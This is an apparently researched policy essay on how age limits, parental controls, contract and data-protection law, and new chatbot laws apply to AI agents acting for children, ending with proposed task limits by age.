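The age rules for Gemini in Chrome seem to have changed during 2026. In June, Google required users to be 18 or over. By August, Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* said that parents who supervise a child of 13 or over could turn off the child's access, so some teenagers had apparently gained it. They may have been able to use only the ordinary chat, which answers questions about a web page, and not auto browse. Spark, which can use auto browse for its own tasks, was still limited to adults in October.

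Younger children can chat with Gemini outside Europe's main markets if a parent turns it on in Family Link, Google's app for managing a child's account. Google suggests that these parents remind children not to enter their address, their school's name or information about their family. This advice is sensible for chat, but it would be hard to follow with an agent that fills in a club's membership form, since the form asks for much of the same information.

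### A child on an adult's account

Age limits apply to accounts, and the person using an account may not be its owner. Suppose the girl's father has Spark on the family computer and leaves himself signed in. As far as Google can tell from the account, an adult is giving the instructions. Through Chrome, Spark can reach any website he is signed in to, and it can use his saved passwords if he has given permission. It will ask for confirmation before it emails the club, but his daughter can confirm.

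Shared ChatGPT accounts have a similar weakness. Darko, the Serbian 13-year-old whose family was thinking of paying one fee for everyone, would have used an account that might look like an adult's. OpenAI stops estimating a user's age once the user has verified it. If Darko's mother proved that she was an adult and then let him use her account, his conversations wouldn't lead OpenAI to move it into the teen version.

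A child can use a smart speaker without finding an unlocked screen. Google addresses this problem with Voice Match, which families can set up on shared devices to tell people apart by their voices. Children under 13 can't use Voice Match with the Gemini app, but according to Google's guidance for parents, it still works on speakers and smart displays that support Google Assistant, the company's older voice assistant. Recognising the child's voice is useful only if the speaker then limits what she can do. Otherwise, she could still have it add a club meeting to her father's calendar.

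### Guessing a user's age

Age limits also fail when a child gives a false date of birth for her own account. OpenAI tries to catch this with age prediction, which it began using widely in January 2026. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the software considers the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it and how old the account is. If it estimates that the user is under 18, OpenAI can apply the teen version even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

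The software can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor, and OpenAI can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the software misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would leave 24 minors in the adult version and put 40 adults in the teen version. A more cautious setting might miss only 12 minors but wrongly flag 80 adults.

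All the numbers in this example are invented except the 12%, which was reported. In March 2026, The Decoder, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that OpenAI's system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. It also wrote that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would have been in the wrong version, though the system may have improved since.

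ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version and worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age. Depending on the country, they may have to take a live selfie, upload a government ID, or both. A company called Persona checks these and deletes them within seven days.

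OpenAI is more likely to hear about adults it mistakes for minors than about minors it mistakes for adults. An adult who loses access to the adult version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. A 15-year-old whom the software treats as an adult gets no such message and probably has little wish to complain. Her parents could add protections by linking their account to hers, but they would first have to know she had an account, and she would have to accept the link.

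In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI promised to use the teen version when it wasn't confident of someone's age. This risks wrongly restricting some adults so that fewer children are missed. It doesn't help when the software is confident about someone's age but wrong.

Teenagers can already use ChatGPT Work, so a 15-year-old who passes for an adult on ChatGPT mainly gains access to content that OpenAI would otherwise restrict. On Google, where the agent is only for adults, passing for an adult could give her access to the agent itself. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* reports that Google has tested estimating users' ages in the United States from signals such as searches and YouTube viewing.

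Estimating a user's age is only useful if the company acts on the estimate. Figueira and colleagues tested this with 1,050 automated conversations in December 2025 and January 2026. They wrote messages for imaginary children of 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to suit each age ("i am terning 6 this yer"). Some messages stated the child's age or school year, and others only hinted at it, such as by mentioning *Peppa Pig*. They then asked the chatbot how old the user was.

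When the messages included the user's age, the five chatbots estimated it correctly 93% to 99% of the time. When the messages only hinted at it, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child, although the companies' policies barred most such users. Some insisted that the user wasn't a child while replying with emojis and childish slang.

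OpenAI was only beginning to introduce age prediction as this test ended, so ChatGPT might do better now. But age prediction looks for users under 18. If it identified the 12-year-old girl as a minor but not as under 13, she would probably get the teen version, with its web-browsing agent, instead of being kept off ChatGPT.

### Rules about content, and a test that involved purchases

In December 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with principles for users aged 13 to 17. In its summary of them, the company said ChatGPT should take extra care with teenagers on self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, graphic content, dangerous activities and substances, body image, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. These rules mostly cover what ChatGPT should discuss and how, so an agent could email a climbing instructor a girl's address and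 say when she'll be alone without breaking any of them.

The rest of the Model Spec also applies to teenagers, so these principles aren't the only limits on what an agent may do for them. OpenAI moved slightly closer to testing actions in August 2026, when it announced new evaluations for users under 18 that cover "age-restricted goods and services", among other subjects. However, it describes these as tests of sensitive content. A model that refuses to tell a 15-year-old where to buy a vape might do well on them, but an agent would also have to avoid adding one to her shopping basket.

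OpenAI discourages teenagers from delegating most clearly when it comes to homework. When ChatGPT for Teens detects that a user is trying to shortcut an assignment, it can suggest a study mode that works through the problem step by step. Torney and Radesky ask how easily a frustrated teenager could get around this by switching modes or logging out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a help page updated around the start of December 2026, also mentions a reminder to check some images for sensitive information before uploading them. OpenAI lists no similar reminder for information an agent is about to send to someone else.

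In November 2025, Lyonne Zhu of the Family Online Safety Institute, which OpenAI later joined as a member, ran an early outside test of OpenAI's parental controls using a simulated teenager's account. Zhu's report, *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, describes weaknesses involving purchases made within a chat, age checks, delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content. According to Malwarebytes, the testers concluded that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent" in blocking harmful content.

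A test with a simulated account can reveal a gap, but not how many teenagers encounter it. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the test also predates ChatGPT for Teens, so it can't establish how the current product performs. Some of the problems may remain, since OpenAI still warns parents that changes to settings may not take effect immediately and may apply only to new conversations.

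It is harder to tell whether a 14-year-old's agent can make purchases, such as paying for a climbing course. OpenAI's list of parental controls doesn't mention purchases, though the company may block them for teenagers in some other way. *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, OpenAI's table comparing the adult and teen versions, covers advertising, health records, safe search and video, but neither purchases nor ChatGPT Work.

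## What does the law say when software acts for a minor?

If the girl were 14 and her agent could make purchases, she might press "Allow" once and have it accept the climbing club's terms, pay $120 for a ten-week course with a saved card, and give the club her details. DRCF calls this "bundling", but the law treats the steps separately and applies different ages to them. In most of the United States, she could cancel the purchase until she turned 18 and for a while afterwards, but under federal law she has not needed a parent's consent to share her data since she turned 13.

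### Can she cancel the purchase?

A minor can make a contract, but it usually binds only the other side. In American law, most such contracts are "voidable": the minor can cancel them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, but the adult or company has to honour them. Under English law, a business usually can't enforce a contract against a minor unless the minor confirms it after turning 18. In Scotland, people can make binding contracts from 16, although a court can set aside some harmful ones made at 16 or 17.

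The club would therefore have to keep the girl's place if she wanted it, and refund her if she didn't. If she cancelled after four of the ten sessions, the club would have to refund the whole $120 in many American states. In others, it would deduct $48 for the sessions she had used and refund $72.

The main exception is for "necessaries", which are things that a minor needs and doesn't already have. She must pay a reasonable price for these, which may be less than she agreed to pay. In *Nash v Inman*, an English case from 1908, a tailor sued an under-age Cambridge student over clothes he had bought, including 11 fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because the student's father had already given him enough to wear. Climbing lessons are unlikely to be necessaries for a girl who lives with her parents, but a winter coat might be for a 17-year-old who lives alone.

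Using software doesn't prevent a contract from forming. Every American state except New York has adopted a uniform law under which "electronic agents" can make contracts even if nobody reviews what they do. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), explains that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. On this view, the agent's purchase is the girl's own, and she can cancel it like any other.

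This gives her more protection from an agent's mistakes than her father has. If it signed her up for a year instead of ten weeks, she could cancel because of her age, while an adult would need another reason. The uniform law lets people undo some of their own mistakes when a seller's automated system gives them no chance to correct an error, but that rule doesn't cover mistakes made by the buyer's own software.

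The outcome is less clear if the girl uses her father's agent. As Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, an agent presents its user's credentials, so the club would think it was dealing with him. A minor can make a contract on an adult's behalf, so the contract would bind the father if he had told her to book the course. If he had only left himself signed in, a court would have to decide whether he had authorised the purchase or had given the club good reason to think he had.

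In 2012, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit against Facebook go ahead on claims that children could undo their purchases. The case involved a mother who had let her son spend $20 on her card in a game called *Ninja Saga*. Facebook stored the card details, and he spent several hundred dollars more, apparently thinking it was game money. An agent with a saved card could run up charges faster, with fewer signs for the child to notice.

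An agent might also tick a box confirming that its user is 18. American states disagree about whether a minor who lies about her age can still cancel, and it is unclear whether she has lied if the software ticked the box without asking her. California's Family Code bars minors from giving "a delegation of power". If instructing an agent counted as one, the purchase could be void from the start, and neither the minor nor the seller could enforce it. Treating the agent as just a tool avoids this result, but courts have not settled the question.

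Cancelling also has limits. The girl could probably void a liability waiver that the agent accepted for her, although American states differ on whether a waiver signed by her parent would bind her. She might also try to void the agent provider's terms, such as Google's rule that users are responsible for its agent's mistakes. But in 2008 an American court refused to let high-school students void their agreement with Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, after they had benefited from using it. A refund also wouldn't remove her address from the club's records.

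### Who can consent to the use of her data?

The main American law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA. It requires companies to get verifiable consent from a parent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to other services that know a particular user is under 13, but it exempts most non-profits.

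Changes to the COPPA rules that became binding in April 2026 require companies to get separate consent before disclosing a child's data to others, unless the service can't work without the disclosure. A company could probably give a 12-year-old's name to the club she wants to join without this consent, but would need it to give her name to another company to train AI.

COPPA covers information collected from a child, but not information about a child that an adult supplies. If the girl's father told his agent to sign her up, the club wouldn't need his consent under COPPA. If she used his agent while he was out, the law would treat the sign-up differently, but the club would have no way to know because it would receive exactly the same form.

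In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets 16 as the age at which a child can consent to an online service using her data, but lets countries lower it to 13. Germany and Ireland have kept 16, France uses 15, Austria uses 14 and Sweden uses 13. Britain also uses 13. Below these ages, a parent has to consent. The GDPR does not change contract law, so a 13-year-old in Sweden may be able to consent to an agent reading her calendar without being able to make a binding purchase through it.

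These ages matter only when a company relies on consent to use data. The GDPR also allows other grounds, such as carrying out a contract, so an agent's provider may not need to ask the girl or her parents. A 2025 Italian law goes further and requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI at all. Its wording covers access to AI technologies generally, so it should apply to agents as well as chatbots.

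The GDPR gives extra protection to health information, such as the girl's asthma, and a company often needs explicit consent to use it. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the January 2026 report on agents by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, warns that such consent may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice. An agent could also infer a condition that nobody mentioned, for example from an inhaler in her shopping history. If she doesn't know about the inference, she can't meaningfully consent to its use.

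Britain also has a children's code, which the ICO wrote and must take into account when it enforces data protection law. The code covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if they have an adults-only rule. It requires these services to put the child's best interests first, collect as little data as possible and have a compelling reason for disclosing a child's data. For example, joining a club is a good reason to share a name and contact number, but a weak reason to share a medical history.

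The ICO's report on agents doesn't explain how the code applies to them, and the ICO stresses that the report isn't formal guidance. It says that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data, and it describes controls such as a spending limit above which an agent must ask permission. It also lists age verification as a possible safeguard, but that passage doesn't explain what an agent should do once it knows that its user is 12. The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* describes unreliable agents built into education platforms and social media, but doesn't mention children.

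The joint paper by the four British regulators (DRCF) mentions children only in passing. It explains that an agent that searches more than one website might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. The agent's provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of children encountering harmful content, such as material that shames people for their bodies. An agent comparing four climbing clubs might therefore have to shield the girl from harmful content on a club's page, but this duty wouldn't stop it from sending that club her address.

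### Do the new AI laws cover actions?

Laws about AI and children mostly regulate what a system says to a child.

| Measure | Latest known status | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on exploiting age | In force since February 2025 | Harmful distortion of people's behaviour |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | What chatbots say to users |
| California's newer chatbot law | Signed in September 2026 | Risk assessments and audits |
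| New York's chatbot law | Signed in October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | What chatbots say to minors and reuse about them |
| GUARD Act (US) | Awaiting a full Senate vote in June 2026 | Companion chatbots and age checks |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Discussion draft in August 2026 | Agents that put their provider ahead of the user |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act can cover actions taken by AI, because it applies to AI systems in general. It prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

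These conditions wouldn't cover most of what could go wrong at the climbing club. An agent that pressed a lonely 12-year-old into emptying her savings account might meet them. An agent that chose a partner club costing $15 more without telling her probably wouldn't, because the harm is small. One that emailed the wrong organiser by mistake wouldn't be exploiting her age. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a related criticism, that the Act and American state laws rely on predefined categories of risk and can miss harms such as hidden commissions.

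The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. This seems to include ChatGPT and its agent, despite the word "companion" in the title. The law bans 12 kinds of features for users under 18, such as claiming to be human, flattering the user, and encouraging self-harm or secrecy. None of the 12 mentions making purchases, sending messages or sharing data with a third party.

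Two of them could still affect what an agent does. One stops a system from using health information or "matters personal to the user" that it learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. The agent couldn't mention the girl's asthma in today's email to the club if she had told it last week, but this rule would allow it if she had told it ten minutes ago. Depending on how courts interpret "personal", the rule might also prevent an agent from reusing her address, which would be safer but would mean asking for it every time.

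The other bans outputs that facilitate, among other things, unlawful drug or alcohol use. An order for vodka is arguably such an output, even if the agent sends it to a shop and shows the teenager nothing. But the law doesn't define "output", and a company could argue that the word covers only what the system tells its user.

The exemptions also show that the legislators had conversation in mind. The law exempts a system that exists only to provide customer service or make a task more efficient, if it can't respond on other topics. An agent that only booked sports clubs might therefore be exempt, even though it could send a child's address to dozens of strangers.

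The Business Council, a New York business group, complained in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version of the law would cover educational and general-purpose tools. The final version still seems to cover general assistants, but they can serve minors if they avoid the banned features.

Companies must check users' ages before offering those features, and can't rely only on a user's claim to be an adult. If a user passes the check, a chatbot may flatter them or pretend to be human, but the check doesn't affect whether it can spend their money. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. A company can't use its terms of service to shift liability for a violation to the user. That rule would do more to protect users from an agent's mistakes if the law covered more of those mistakes.

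Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's newer law seven weeks earlier, on 10 September, as part of a package that also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Developers must assess their chatbots' risks to children each year, publish the results and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). This approach could cover actions more easily than New York's list of forbidden outputs, since an assessor can examine what happens when a 14-year-old tells an agent to buy something. Whether developers have to examine such cases depends on how the law and its auditors define a risk to children.

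Congress has been slower. The GUARD Act would require age checks and restrict chatbots that simulate relationships with minors. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in April, and describes two others, one requiring parental controls and one banning the use of minors' personal data to train AI. None of the three had become law by mid-June. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the current session ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

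General consumer law may do more about purchases than any of these measures. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency. Apple hadn't told parents that entering a password to approve one purchase in a child's game also allowed unlimited purchases for the next 15 minutes. An agent could cause the same problem if one approval covered more than the parent realised. States can also use consumer law. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

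### Whose side must an agent take?

An agent could obey all these laws and still choose a climbing club because the club pays the agent's provider. In June 2026, US senator Mark Warner proposed a law against this kind of conflict of interest. According to *AI AGENT Act*, his office's summary of the draft, an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like" way. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to put someone else's interests first.

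The bill would require agents to act transparently in the user's best interest and restrict their providers from making money from the user's data. The FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents and could act against products that broke users' trust. The summary doesn't mention minors.

In a Stanford brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a similar duty and explain why existing law doesn't impose it. Human agents, such as estate agents, owe loyalty to the people they act for, but software can't owe anyone a duty and has no money to pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to impose the duty on the company behind the software, because the user doesn't directly control what the company does. The brief therefore recommends that Congress place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents.

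Those companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and make sure it didn't steer users towards partners in ways that materially harmed the users' interests. They could use data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. The agent would need the user's explicit approval before taking certain high-stakes actions.

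The ban on harmful steering would probably help a child more than disclosure would. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for people with the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and a 12-year-old may not know what a referral fee is. But they would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so the rules might not cover a climbing club at first. Their brief also doesn't discuss minors, so it is unclear whose approval would count when the user is a child.

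It is also unclear what an agent's duty of loyalty requires when a parent and child want different things. Suppose the girl wants to join the club where her friends climb, and her mother wants the cheaper one that finishes before dark. If the agent owes this duty to the account holder, it should follow the mother on her account and the daughter on the daughter's. That rule is easy to apply, but it makes the protection of the child's interests depend on who signed up. If the agent owes the duty to whoever gives the instruction, a child could use the agent to get around a sensible limit set by a parent.

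Lawyers who represent children face a similar problem. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer should keep as normal a lawyer-client relationship with a child as possible, and a parent who pays the bill can't direct the lawyer's judgement. But a lawyer can talk to the child, notice fear or confusion, and act to protect a client who is in danger. An agent given only one typed sentence about a climbing club has much less information about the child.

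An agent could also serve the child's best interests, as the British children's code requires of online services. It could then consider a parent's legitimate concerns without treating every parental instruction as final. However, this gives the company that built the agent a large say in what is good for the child, and its own interests might lead it to conclude that the child should use its product more.

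A hidden commission benefits neither a child nor her parent, so lawmakers could ban harmful commercial steering without deciding which of them the agent serves. They would have to decide that before settling what the agent may keep private. New York's law forbids a chatbot from encouraging a minor to keep their conversations secret, but doesn't require it to report them to a parent. The British code requires services to show a child an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring her. An agent that followed both rules might still expose a 15-year-old who asked it to book a counsellor because of trouble at home, by putting the appointment in the family calendar.

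## How should limits on an agent's freedom to act vary with age?

Google would make the 12-year-old wait six years for an agent that could email a climbing club, and OpenAI would make her wait one. Researchers haven't established the age at which a child can supervise an agent, so either company could be wrong. The policy proposals are of limited help because most were written with chatbots in mind. But the proposals differ on who should decide when a child is ready, which matters even more once a system can send messages and spend money.

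### Waiting until 18

A single cut-off at 18 is easy to understand. The company needs to know only whether a user is at least 18, and nobody has to judge whether a particular child is mature enough. UNICEF Innocenti's *Growing with Rights* (2026), a study of how law and policy should treat children's developing abilities, treats age as an unreliable measure of ability but defends fixed limits for decisions such as marriage. Even if some 16-year-olds understand what marriage involves, the adults who decide which ones do may be biased or have something to gain, and relatives can pressure a child into agreeing.

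Agent companies also have a stake in the decision. If a company could decide which 15-year-olds were mature enough to use its agent, it would gain a user each time it approved one. A fixed age prevents the company from making that decision. Adults' poor record with approval prompts is another reason to wait.

The weakness of the cut-off at 18 is that it treats all actions alike. A 17-year-old couldn't have an agent buy her a cinema ticket, but on her next birthday she could give it access to her email, calendar and bank card without any practice. UNICEF Innocenti's argument about marriage also depends on the harm being grave and lasting, and buying the wrong cinema ticket doesn't cause that kind of harm. The argument applies much better to an agent that takes out loans or places bets.

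OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers from AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid search engines until they turned 18. OpenAI argues that this would leave them less prepared, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. The comparison is fair for finding information, but an agent could also act for a child, such as by writing to a stranger in the child's name, which a search engine doesn't do. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in teenagers having access to AI, and its figure doesn't measure how much they benefit from using ChatGPT.

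A strict limit may also push teenagers towards tools with fewer safeguards. A 15-year-old who can't have her own agent could use her father's, which would treat her as an adult. UNICEF Innocenti warns that overly restrictive parenting can lead children to hide what they do online. It cites research with 248 American parents in which restrictive monitoring was associated with more problematic internet use among their adolescents, while active monitoring in close families was not. The association may be partly because parents impose restrictions after they notice a problem. The objection is also weaker for a 7-year-old, who has fewer ways around a limit and is less likely to notice it.

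Keeping children away from AI altogether may no longer be possible. Alannah & Madeline Foundation (2026), reporting a discussion among 16 experts, notes that Australia eventually removed children under 16 from social media platforms, but concludes that this "will not be an option for AI". AI is built into search engines and school software, so there is no single account to close. Agents are easier to restrict because a company can turn off sending messages and making purchases for younger users and leave everything else on.

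### Who holds the controls?

OpenAI currently gives teenagers access by default and lets parents change the settings. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* recommends that other companies also use protective settings when they can't determine a user's age, and give parents controls that support "age-appropriate independence". It also recommends that companies assess risks every year with children's developmental stage in mind. But OpenAI puts everyone from 13 to 17 into the same teen version, so a parent will usually have to change the settings to give a 13-year-old's agent less freedom than a 17-year-old's.

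*Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, published in July 2026 by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, would give parents much more power. It proposes that any minor who uses a major chatbot should have a custodial account, linked to a parent's by default, that gives the parent the final say. Parents would know that their child was using AI, choose how closely to monitor that use, and set limits. One parent might want a weekly summary and another an immediate alert. Parents could also type rules in ordinary words, such as keeping conversations no stronger than a PG-13 film.

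The institute's best argument comes from parents who tried to supervise and couldn't. A Texas mother said in a December 2024 lawsuit that she and her husband had banned social media at home and blocked every app rated above 12+. When their son was 15, he downloaded Character.AI, a chatbot app then rated 12+. They noticed that he had changed, searched his phone and found nothing. In another case, OpenAI's system flagged more than 300 of a 16-year-old's messages as about self-harm, but according to his family's complaint, his parents received no warning before he died. OpenAI has since introduced alerts for parents.

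These allegations concern conversations, but parents who can't see an agent's emails or purchases could know just as little about what it does.

Typed rules would suit an agent quite well. A mother could write, "She can email her teachers but nobody else", which is more precise than a switch that allows or blocks the whole web. The agent would still have to interpret the rule, as it does the girl's loose instructions. It might reasonably count a climbing coach as a teacher, but the mother could have good reason to disagree.

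Parents may also be no better than their children at supervising an agent. In the ten countries that UNICEF (2026) surveyed, parents were far less likely than children to use AI. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which several UN bodies signed, lists parents and teachers alongside children as people who lack AI literacy.

But a mother doesn't need to know how an agent works to see that it is about to give a stranger her address. She probably knows more than her daughter about strangers, money and liability waivers, so the agent should ask her about those and ask her daughter about climbing. If the agent asks the mother about everything, she may start pressing "Allow" without reading, and then the custodial account gives the family a false sense of security.

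Monitoring also reduces teenagers' privacy. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to alert parents to words such as "depressed", "anxiety", "sex" and "murder". A 15-year-old studying *Macbeth* could set off many alerts, and her father might miss an important one. A girl who knows that "depressed" triggers an alert may also stop asking for help. The institute would let parents, but not teenagers, decide how much parents see.

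Parents could get most of the protection of monitoring a teenager's agent by seeing what the agent does, but not what the teenager tells it. They might see payments above a certain amount and messages to new contacts, but not the conversations behind them. This would be less intrusive than reading everything, and an unexpected payment is better evidence of a problem than the word "murder" in a conversation. Payments and messages to health and counselling services would still need to be exempt, and the teenager should be able to see exactly what her parents can see.

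In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues against bans for minors, age checks for every user and restrictions on content. Ambrose thinks such rules cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The main proposal is a "child flag", a setting a parent turns on once per device to signal to apps and websites that the user is a child. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and other users would not have to prove their age.

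The flag is a good idea for a child who opens a website herself. But if her agent opens it from a remote computer, the website may detect only that computer and not her tablet. The agent would have to pass the flag on, and websites would need rules about what a flagged agent may buy or sign as well as what a flagged child may see. Ambrose also recommends requiring companies to disclose paid content, which could reveal that a climbing club had paid for its place at the top of the list.

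Ambrose, the America First Policy Institute and the White House all give parents the central role. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the Trump administration has asked Congress to give parents tools to manage children's privacy settings, screen time, content exposure and account controls. Of these, only account controls seem likely to cover what an agent sends or buys.

In practice, the think tanks' schemes differ mainly in what happens when a parent does nothing. Under Ambrose's scheme, the flag stays off and websites treat the child like anyone else. The custodial scheme still links the child's account to a parent's, but a parent who never opens the settings will probably never read the alerts. Either way, the child depends on limits that work without a parent, such as a rule that stops an agent from giving a 10-year-old's address to a new contact. Companies therefore need to get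 these built-in limits right first, because children who get little help at home rely on them most.

### Limits that loosen as a child grows

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, offers a principle for changing limits gradually. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' responsibility to guide their children "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The phrase "evolving capacities" appears only twice in the Convention, but *The principle of evolving capacities under the UN Convention* counts more than 80 uses in the official commentaries of the committee that monitors it.

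Committee on the Rights of the Child (2023) says that as children learn and experience more, parents should replace direction with reminders and advice, and later with "an exchange on an equal footing". The change has no fixed age. The committee also rejects children's immaturity as an excuse for authoritarian control. The Digital Futures Commission's *Age appropriate* applies the principle to digital products and describes it as a transfer of responsibility for decisions from parent to child.

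An agent could follow the same progression. At first, it would draft an email and an adult would decide whether to send it. Later, the child would decide, with a reminder to check for personal details. Later still, the agent would send routine messages without asking, and the teenager would consult a parent when she wanted to.

Zhao, who founded Oxford's Child-Centred AI Design Lab, argues in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence* that this needn't mean keeping children from delegating. Psychologists use the term "proxy agency" for relying on someone with more resources, expertise or power to act on one's behalf. A child who gets an agent to find her a club may therefore be exercising her own agency, provided that the agent pursues her goal. Zhao warns against assuming that children have little agency, which holds back their development, and against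 assuming that they have an adult's capacity, which ignores their vulnerability. For adolescents, Zhao recommends making it easy to seek help but leaving the choice to them.

This account of what limits are for is attractive, but developers would struggle to turn it into settings. *Agency in child–AI interaction* reviewed 25 recent studies and found that researchers rarely define agency explicitly. Some treat it as something children already have, and others as something children need to develop. Oxford CCAI's *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children* (2026) adds that a major international review of AI risks identified human autonomy as a central concern but left significant gaps in the evidence about children.

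UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* has a similar problem. Its ten requirements include keeping children safe, explaining AI to them and preparing them for future developments, but they don't settle whether an 11-year-old's agent should be able to send an email. The additions UNICEF highlights in its latest (2025) edition cover AI companions, supply chains and armed conflict, among other subjects, but not agents that act for a child.

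Any age-based rule will be wrong for many children. UNICEF Innocenti calls age alone "never an adequate proxy" for ability, because children's skills develop at different rates and depend on their experience. A 10-year-old who helps in her parents' shop may be better at spotting a bad purchase than a 14-year-old who has never paid for anything.

An agent could start under supervision and gain freedom as the child shows that she can direct it. UNICEF Innocenti describes a similar approach to driving in countries that let people drive before 18 if they take lessons, have a qualified supervisor, display learner plates and pass a practical test.

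The practical test would be hard to design, though. Suppose an agent shows a child five emails with planted errors and lets her send emails alone if she finds at least four. A child who finds 90% of such errors would pass about 92% of the time. One who finds only half would still pass about 19% of the time, and if she could take the test three times, her chance of passing at least once would be about 46%. The company would also be marking the test, so the worry about who gains from a pass applies here too.

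A longer record of real tasks would be more reliable than a short quiz, but the company would have to store more information about the child. Age is therefore still a sensible starting point, as long as it isn't the only factor. The company could set starting limits for each age, and a parent and child could agree to loosen or tighten them for a particular task.

Loosening limits gradually also lets children learn to delegate by practising. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI framework is a good start* argues that children develop judgement through "guided exposure, conversation, and trust". UNICEF Innocenti cites evidence that overprotection can undermine adolescents' confidence and ability to cope. But it also describes a Dutch study in which adolescents who reported more overprotection had more problems at age 11, a link that had largely faded by 16. Waiting a few years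 to use an agent is therefore unlikely to do lasting damage by itself.

A child who presses "Send" on fifty good emails written by an agent mainly learns to press "Send". She would learn more from a practice mode in which the agent sent nothing, some drafts contained mistakes, and she found out afterwards which mistakes she had missed. Even a 7-year-old could use this mode safely, years before she had an agent that could send emails.

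### Four tests for a task

Limits on an agent should depend on the task as well as the child's age. A 15-year-old may be ready to have an agent buy her a cinema ticket but not to have it arrange a meeting with a stranger. To tell such tasks apart, it helps to ask whether anyone can undo the action, whether the child can see an error, how much harm an error would do, and who else it would affect.

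Together, the answers give the average loss that checking an action prevents, which is p × d × L. Here, p is the chance that the agent is about to do the wrong thing, d is the chance that the person checking notices, and L is the loss that nobody could put right afterwards, including any loss to other people. L is smaller when the action can be undone, and d is larger when the person checking can see errors.

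Suppose an agent is about to buy a nonrefundable $20 ticket, and it gets the date wrong one time in 20. All the numbers here are invented. A 15-year-old who notices 80% of wrong dates saves an average of 80 cents per ticket by checking. If her father also checks, and notices 80% of the errors she missed, he saves only another 16 cents, which is hardly worth interrupting him at work. Her 7-year-old sister, who notices 10% of wrong dates, saves 10 cents by checking, and their father's check then saves another 72 cents, four and a half times as much as it does with the 15-year-old.

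If the seller refunds all but $2, every figure falls by 90%. A spending limit has a similar effect because it caps L. The calculation works less well for rare but terrible outcomes, such as sending a child's address to someone who wants to hurt her. Nobody can estimate that chance well, and a firm rule is safer than relying on an average.

The table below uses the four tests to set example limits for children aged 7, 11 and 15. No researcher has tested these limits. "Some evidence" means that experiments with children support the reason for the limit, and "judgement" means that the limit rests on reasoning alone.

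| Task | Age 7 | Age 11 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Agent searches sites an adult has chosen and shows its sources (some evidence) | Agent searches the web, shows its sources and suggests a check when a mistake would matter (some evidence) | Agent searches the web and shows its sources (judgement) |
| Emailing a teacher | Agent helps with a draft, and an adult sends it (judgement) | Agent writes a draft, and the child reads and sends it (judgement) | Agent sends routine replies alone and asks the child about anything else (judgement) |
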